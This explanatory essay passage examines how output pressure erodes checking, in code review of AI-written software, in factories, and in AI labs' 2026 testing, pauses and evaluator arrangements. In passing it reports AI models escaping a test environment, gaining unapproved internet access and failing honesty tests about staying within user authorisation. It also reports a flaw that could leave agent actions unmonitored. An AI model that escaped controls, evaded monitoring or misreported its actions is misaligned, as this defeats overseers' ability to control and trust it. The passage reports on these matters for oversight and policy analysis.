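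The alien task had clear rules and a correct answer, and a mistake hurt nobody. Someone checking an AI agent's program must read through code that may contain no faults or several, often without rules that give the answer. The experiments therefore support a concern about hurried checking, but they don't measure how much it would matter in software.

### Twice the code for the same reviewers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied an increase in output at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging makes it part of the product, usually after a colleague has reviewed it. The study covers 802 developers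 and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

The company came close to doubling its output per person only in the tenth month. Little changed when it announced the goal. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and adjusted for changes among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising as developers used the tools more. With strict adjustment for the month, they estimate that output reached 1.5 times its earlier level at the observed amount of use. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

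Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case. Its goal is an example of production pressure, but He and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt hurried.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. As in the multitask problem, the target measured output but not checking.

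A simple queue shows why extra output puts pressure on review. Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day for reviews, each takes 30 minutes on average, and five pull requests arrive a day. The reviewer can finish two an hour, and one arrives each hour. If arrivals are random and review times vary in the way that basic queueing models assume, then:

- average hours from arrival to completed review = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − arrivals per hour)

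This gives 1 / (2 − 1), or one working hour. The table shows what happens as output rises.

| Pull requests a day | Minutes per review | Hours spent reviewing a day | Average hours to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 30 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 9.5 | 30 | 4.75 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 5 | keeps growing |
| 10 | 20 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If each review takes 30 minutes, delays become serious before output doubles, and at ten pull requests a day the reviewer never catches up for long. To keep the average delay at one hour at that rate, the reviewer would have to cut each review to 20 minutes and spend 50 more minutes a day on reviewing. A reviewer who cannot spare the extra time has only 15 minutes for each pull request, half as long as before. The new pull requests at He's company were also larger, so the time for each line of code would fall by more than half.

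The only ways to keep 30-minute reviews are to add reviewers, slow the flow of new code or let some changes through without a human review. The company studied by He and colleagues moved much of the work to automated reviewers, which may be sensible if they find the same faults as people. However, an AI reviewer could miss the same faults as the AI system that wrote the code, and its review would then provide less protection than an independent check.

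### What an unchanged revert rate can hide

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can revert it, which means removing it from the code. He and colleagues found that the rates of reverts and later fixes did not rise as output grew. This is evidence against the idea that the company doubled its output by adding a lot of obviously broken code to its product.

The company's revert rate also did not rise as much as a simple model of code review would predict. Suppose every pull request contains one fault that takes a reviewer 15 minutes to find on average, with the same chance of finding it in each minute of looking. A 30-minute review would miss 14% of faults and a 15-minute review 37%. If developers later reverted every change with a missed fault, cutting reviews from 30 to 15 minutes would raise the revert rate to more than two and a half times its earlier level. At least one of these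 assumptions must therefore be wrong for this company. The AI tools may have written code with fewer faults, automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the earlier human reviews may have found few faults.

The faults may also be present but unnoticed. Developers revert a change when they see that something has gone wrong, but a security weakness can remain in a product for years without causing visible trouble. If fewer people read the code carefully, they may find fewer reasons to revert it. Workplace injury records have the same problem when pressure discourages reporting.

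Faults that take time to appear are more likely to be missing from the study's count for its last month, April 2026, when output per person was nearly twice its old level. Faults in the newest code had only days or weeks to appear, compared with two years for those in code from early 2024.

If the revert rate per change stays the same while output doubles, the number of reverts also doubles, and users are exposed to all of the product's faults. But the newer changes were larger, so the same rate per change could mean fewer reverts per line of code.

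Reverts also don't measure what reviewers learn. Code review helps colleagues understand parts of the product they did not write, and they probably learn less when they approve a change without comment. The company would notice that loss only when somebody had to repair code that no person had read closely.

The results of He and colleagues therefore support only the narrow conclusion that human checking became less thorough without an increase in the failures the company recorded. To find out whether hidden faults had increased, researchers could randomly sample merged changes from before and after the rise in output and have reviewers examine them slowly without knowing when each change was made.

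## What protects safety when output and deadlines matter

Some researchers who study factories think a company can make its checks slower and more careful without losing output, though companies usually expect to lose some. *Getting Workplace Safety Right*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on about ten years of research by three people in American and Canadian manufacturing and distribution plants. They found no evidence that protecting workers made a plant less competitive, although many managers told them that the only way to get work done was to put workers at risk.

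### Do safety and output have to compete?

The researchers contrast two foundries. At one, managers launched an improvement programme called SUPA, for "See, Understand, Plan, and Act". The workers, who did not feel safe, said it stood for "Safety Unless Production Affected". Managers at the other foundry counted output in "safe-tons" and refused to push for more than the plant could produce safely. According to its internal data, that foundry was among the industry's leaders in both efficiency and safety.

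Early adopters of OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety, were already safer than average, and their safety, productivity and sales all improved after certification. But these companies chose when to seek certification, and other changes they made around the same time may have contributed to the improvements.

*Safety Reloaded*, a draft paper by Camuffo, De Stefano and Paolino, covers 32 departments of one tyre maker, in nine plants across seven countries. Departments that made fuller use of lean production, which aims to remove waste such as excess stock and needless movement, were safer. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that lean production, which critics call "management by stress", harms workers mainly when a company adopts only part of it, for example by cutting stock to a minimum without letting workers stop the line. They may be right, but their explanation is hard to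 refute, because a defender can say that any lean plant with many injuries has adopted only part of the system.

*Safety and Production*, an early American survey, tracked changes within industries. In five of them, with 21,172 employees, output rose and accidents became less frequent but more severe. Hardware makers raised output by 4% and halved their accident rate, but severity more than quadrupled. Because they had only 1,314 employees, one or two deaths could explain the rise in severity. Workers may also have stopped reporting minor injuries. The survey warned that higher output could come from better management and equipment, or from pushing a factory past its most efficient point.

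Better management could raise both safety and output, even if every plant has to trade one against the other. The invented figures below show two plants at two speeds.

| | Units per worker per day | Injuries per 100 workers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run plant, normal pace | 100 | 2 |
| Well-run plant, fast pace | 115 | 3 |
| Badly run plant, normal pace | 70 | 5 |
| Badly run plant, fast pace | 80 | 7 |

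Suppose a well-run plant is safer and produces more than a badly run one, whether both run slowly or fast. A researcher comparing the two would see no conflict between safety and output, yet each plant has more injuries when it speeds up. Studies that followed the same workplaces as the pressure on them changed, such as those of American mines, found signs of this trade-off. The manager of the badly run plant can probably improve both safety and output by running it better, but will still have to decide how fast it should go.

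### Remedies for hurried work

The remedies act on different causes, and the evidence for them varies greatly.

| Remedy | What it changes | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spare staff and time | The shortage of time | Before-and-after data with a comparison group |
| Authority to stop work | The personal cost of stopping | Argument and correlations |
| Checklists | Forgotten steps | A simulator trial and conflicting before-and-after data |
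| Limits on quotas | The reward for skipping uncounted work | Argument and indirect data |
| Reviewers independent of the schedule | The reward for approving | A randomised trial of pollution audits |
| Spreading or repeating approvals | Batches of hurried decisions | Argument |

Slack in staffing or schedules directly eases the shortage of time. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set a minimum ratio of nurses to patients in 27 hospitals, and Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared them with 28 others. The odds of a patient dying within 30 days fell by about 11% in the 27 hospitals and did not fall significantly in the others. The hospitals were not chosen at random, and the extra nurses may have helped in ways other than reducing hurry. The evidence for slack in schedules depends more on calculation. In the earlier control room example, five more minutes cut the share of attempts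 that overran from 16% to about 2%.

Managers also tend to use up slack. The anaesthetist had a reserve team, but she put it to work on urgent operations when the surgeons wanted it. Someone therefore needs the authority to keep slack free, even in weeks when nothing goes wrong.

Authority to stop work can help prevent plan continuation and deliberate shortcuts, because workers have less to lose by stopping when nobody punishes them for it. Most justified stops will still look like mistakes. If a mechanic stops whenever there is a 2% chance of a dangerous fault, he will find nothing 49 times out of 50. If each stop takes 20 minutes, the airline loses nearly 17 hours for each fault caught, and mechanics whose manager judges them by their delays will soon learn not to stop.

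Camuffo and colleagues found better safety where managers gave workers more autonomy, but that is a correlation within one company. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends denying promotion to plant managers with bad safety records, however efficient they are. This would give managers, too, more reason to stop unsafe work, but also a reason to hide injuries.

Checklists help guard against memory lapses. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues tested them in 2013 with 17 operating-room teams handling simulated emergencies that required fast action. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps with checklists and 23% without them.

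Studies of surgical checklists in real hospitals conflict. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a World Health Organization checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found that the rate in 101 Ontario hospitals had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The eight hospitals had volunteered and had help introducing the checklist, whereas Ontario's had to report that they were using it. A hurried team can tick boxes without doing the checks. Telling people to pause may achieve little, since residents who were told to be slow and careful with written cases were no more accurate.

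Limits on quotas are meant to reduce the incentive to neglect work that nobody counts. California's warehouse law bars quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules, and it requires employers to tell workers their quotas in writing. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. California's law does not set a maximum pace, so a worker with proper breaks may still have to hurry between them. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million, alleging that it had not given workers written notice of their quotas, and Amazon appealed. The best data on easing the pressure itself come from the pandemic, when Amazon paused its automatic warnings. Injuries fell during the pause, but much else changed too.

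Reviewers have less reason to approve unsafe work if they do not answer to the people who need it finished. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended giving authority over technical requirements to engineers with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board compared Columbia with Challenger and used the US Navy's submarine safety programmes as one of its models, but it had no experimental evidence. A trial in Gujarat, India, offers stronger evidence. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

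The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. It also tested pressure from clients, not deadlines. The FDA's drug reviewers are independent of the companies they regulate but still bunch their approvals before target dates, so reviewers may need protection from deadline pressure as well.

Cohen and colleagues found that drug regulators approved especially many drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year, which suggests they were catching up. The researchers proposed spreading decisions over the year, or holding some drugs from busy periods for a second review before final approval. There is no data yet on whether either proposal works, and if December's applications are simply harder, deciding them in other months would not help. A regulator could test the second review by choosing December approvals at random to review again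 and counting how many decisions change, though patients would wait longer for the drugs it held back.

### Test results, safety cases and outside evaluators

AI companies can apply the same ideas by basing release dates on test results. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed tests of safety and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at reporting what it had done.

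OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before its rival Anthropic listed its shares. OpenAI had clearly given up a release date to meet a standard. To judge whether OpenAI held Astra to that standard, outsiders would need to compare the two models' results on the tests the earlier one failed.

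Even when a model passes a test, the result could be misleading. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomes the halt but warns that training a model to do better on a test it failed may not remove the underlying fault. He also wants independent oversight, so that such choices do not depend on a company's voluntary process.

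A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one before training continues moves the decision to an earlier point, when the company has spent less and may find it easier to stop. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, is examining four claims that could form part of such a case at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

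- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The last claim supports the two before it. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence. Writing the claims down lets a reviewer see that dependence, but so far there are only arguments about whether safety cases improve decisions about AI training. A team with a deadline could also write the case to justify a decision it had already made.

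Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a company and can examine its models and records. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

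Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September, but the programme OpenAI announced in November is narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. That would make it hard to learn whether staff felt rushed. OpenAI replied that there is no standard for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

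The assessors also face time limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. In the earlier model of testing, a flaw that takes a team eight weeks to find on average has a 53% chance of being found within six weeks. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may tell readers how the restrictions limited its work.

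### When pauses and pledges held in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work during the year.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
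| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor replaced it in November |
| November | Anthropic | The first main stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

Most of these decisions followed a visible failure. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the August pause to a model's escape from its test environment. The September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Without the pause, the company might have put off these repairs.

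OpenAI decided when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

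Anthropic's record shows that a general pledge may do little to bind a company. Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that promise, and under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under such a policy, a company would be least likely to pause when its rivals are close, even though those rivals may be just as hurried.

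Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, although he had earlier cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving to safety work.

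As of early December 2026, the delay was still in force. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The company now also waits 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic can therefore end them as easily as it removed its earlier pledge.

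### Why competition can remove one company's slack

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, share a market worth $20 billion a year, and each can either keep three months of safety testing or cut it. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one cuts its testing, it releases its models sooner and takes $16 billion. Each company that cuts testing also adds $2 billion a year to both companies' expected costs, because an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry. The table gives each company's yearly result in billions of dollars.

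| | B keeps testing | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps testing | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 14 |
| A cuts testing | A 14, B 2 | A 6, B 6 |

If Company B keeps testing, Company A earns 14 by cutting tests and 10 by keeping them. If B cuts, A earns 6 by cutting too and 2 by testing. A therefore does better by cutting in either case, and the same is true for B. Both cut and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both kept testing. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which gives the public a further reason to want the tests.

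A penalty can change the result if the expected penalty exceeds the extra $4 billion each company gains by cutting. With a $10 billion fine, regulators must catch more than 40% of cuts. At a detection rate of 20%, the expected fine is $2 billion and both companies still cut, while at 60% it is $6 billion and both keep testing. Embedded evaluators can raise the detection rate, but this changes the companies' calculation only if someone penalizes the cuts they detect.

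The rival could impose that cost. Suppose A and B agree to keep testing, and each will cut testing if it discovers that the other has. A company that cheats gains $4 billion a year until its rival finds out, then loses $4 billion a year. Quick detection would make cheating unattractive, unless a short lead could grow into a lasting one. In AI it might, because companies use their models to help build the next ones. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would weaken that advantage.

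Customers and employees could impose a cost too. If cutting tests won a company $1 billion in extra sales but lost it $2 billion in this way, it would end up with $9 billion, less than the $10 billion it earns by testing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the competition to be more careful a "Race to the Top". Describing his own company's influence, he says other companies become interested in a safety practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that the company also pushes others to go faster by competing to build more powerful AI.

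Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough, because one company that refuses to take part could endanger the public. He wants a law that would let regulators block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, and would require companies to assess a model both when they start training it and when they release it. He gives no figures for the thresholds. In the meantime, lawsuits put some pressure on companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A successful suit would raise the expected cost of cutting tests, but only after harm had occurred and investigators had traced it to the company.

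An agreement also has to cover enough of the competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. He also wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not slow down, a six-week delay by the American leader would use up 12% to 23% of a lead of that length.
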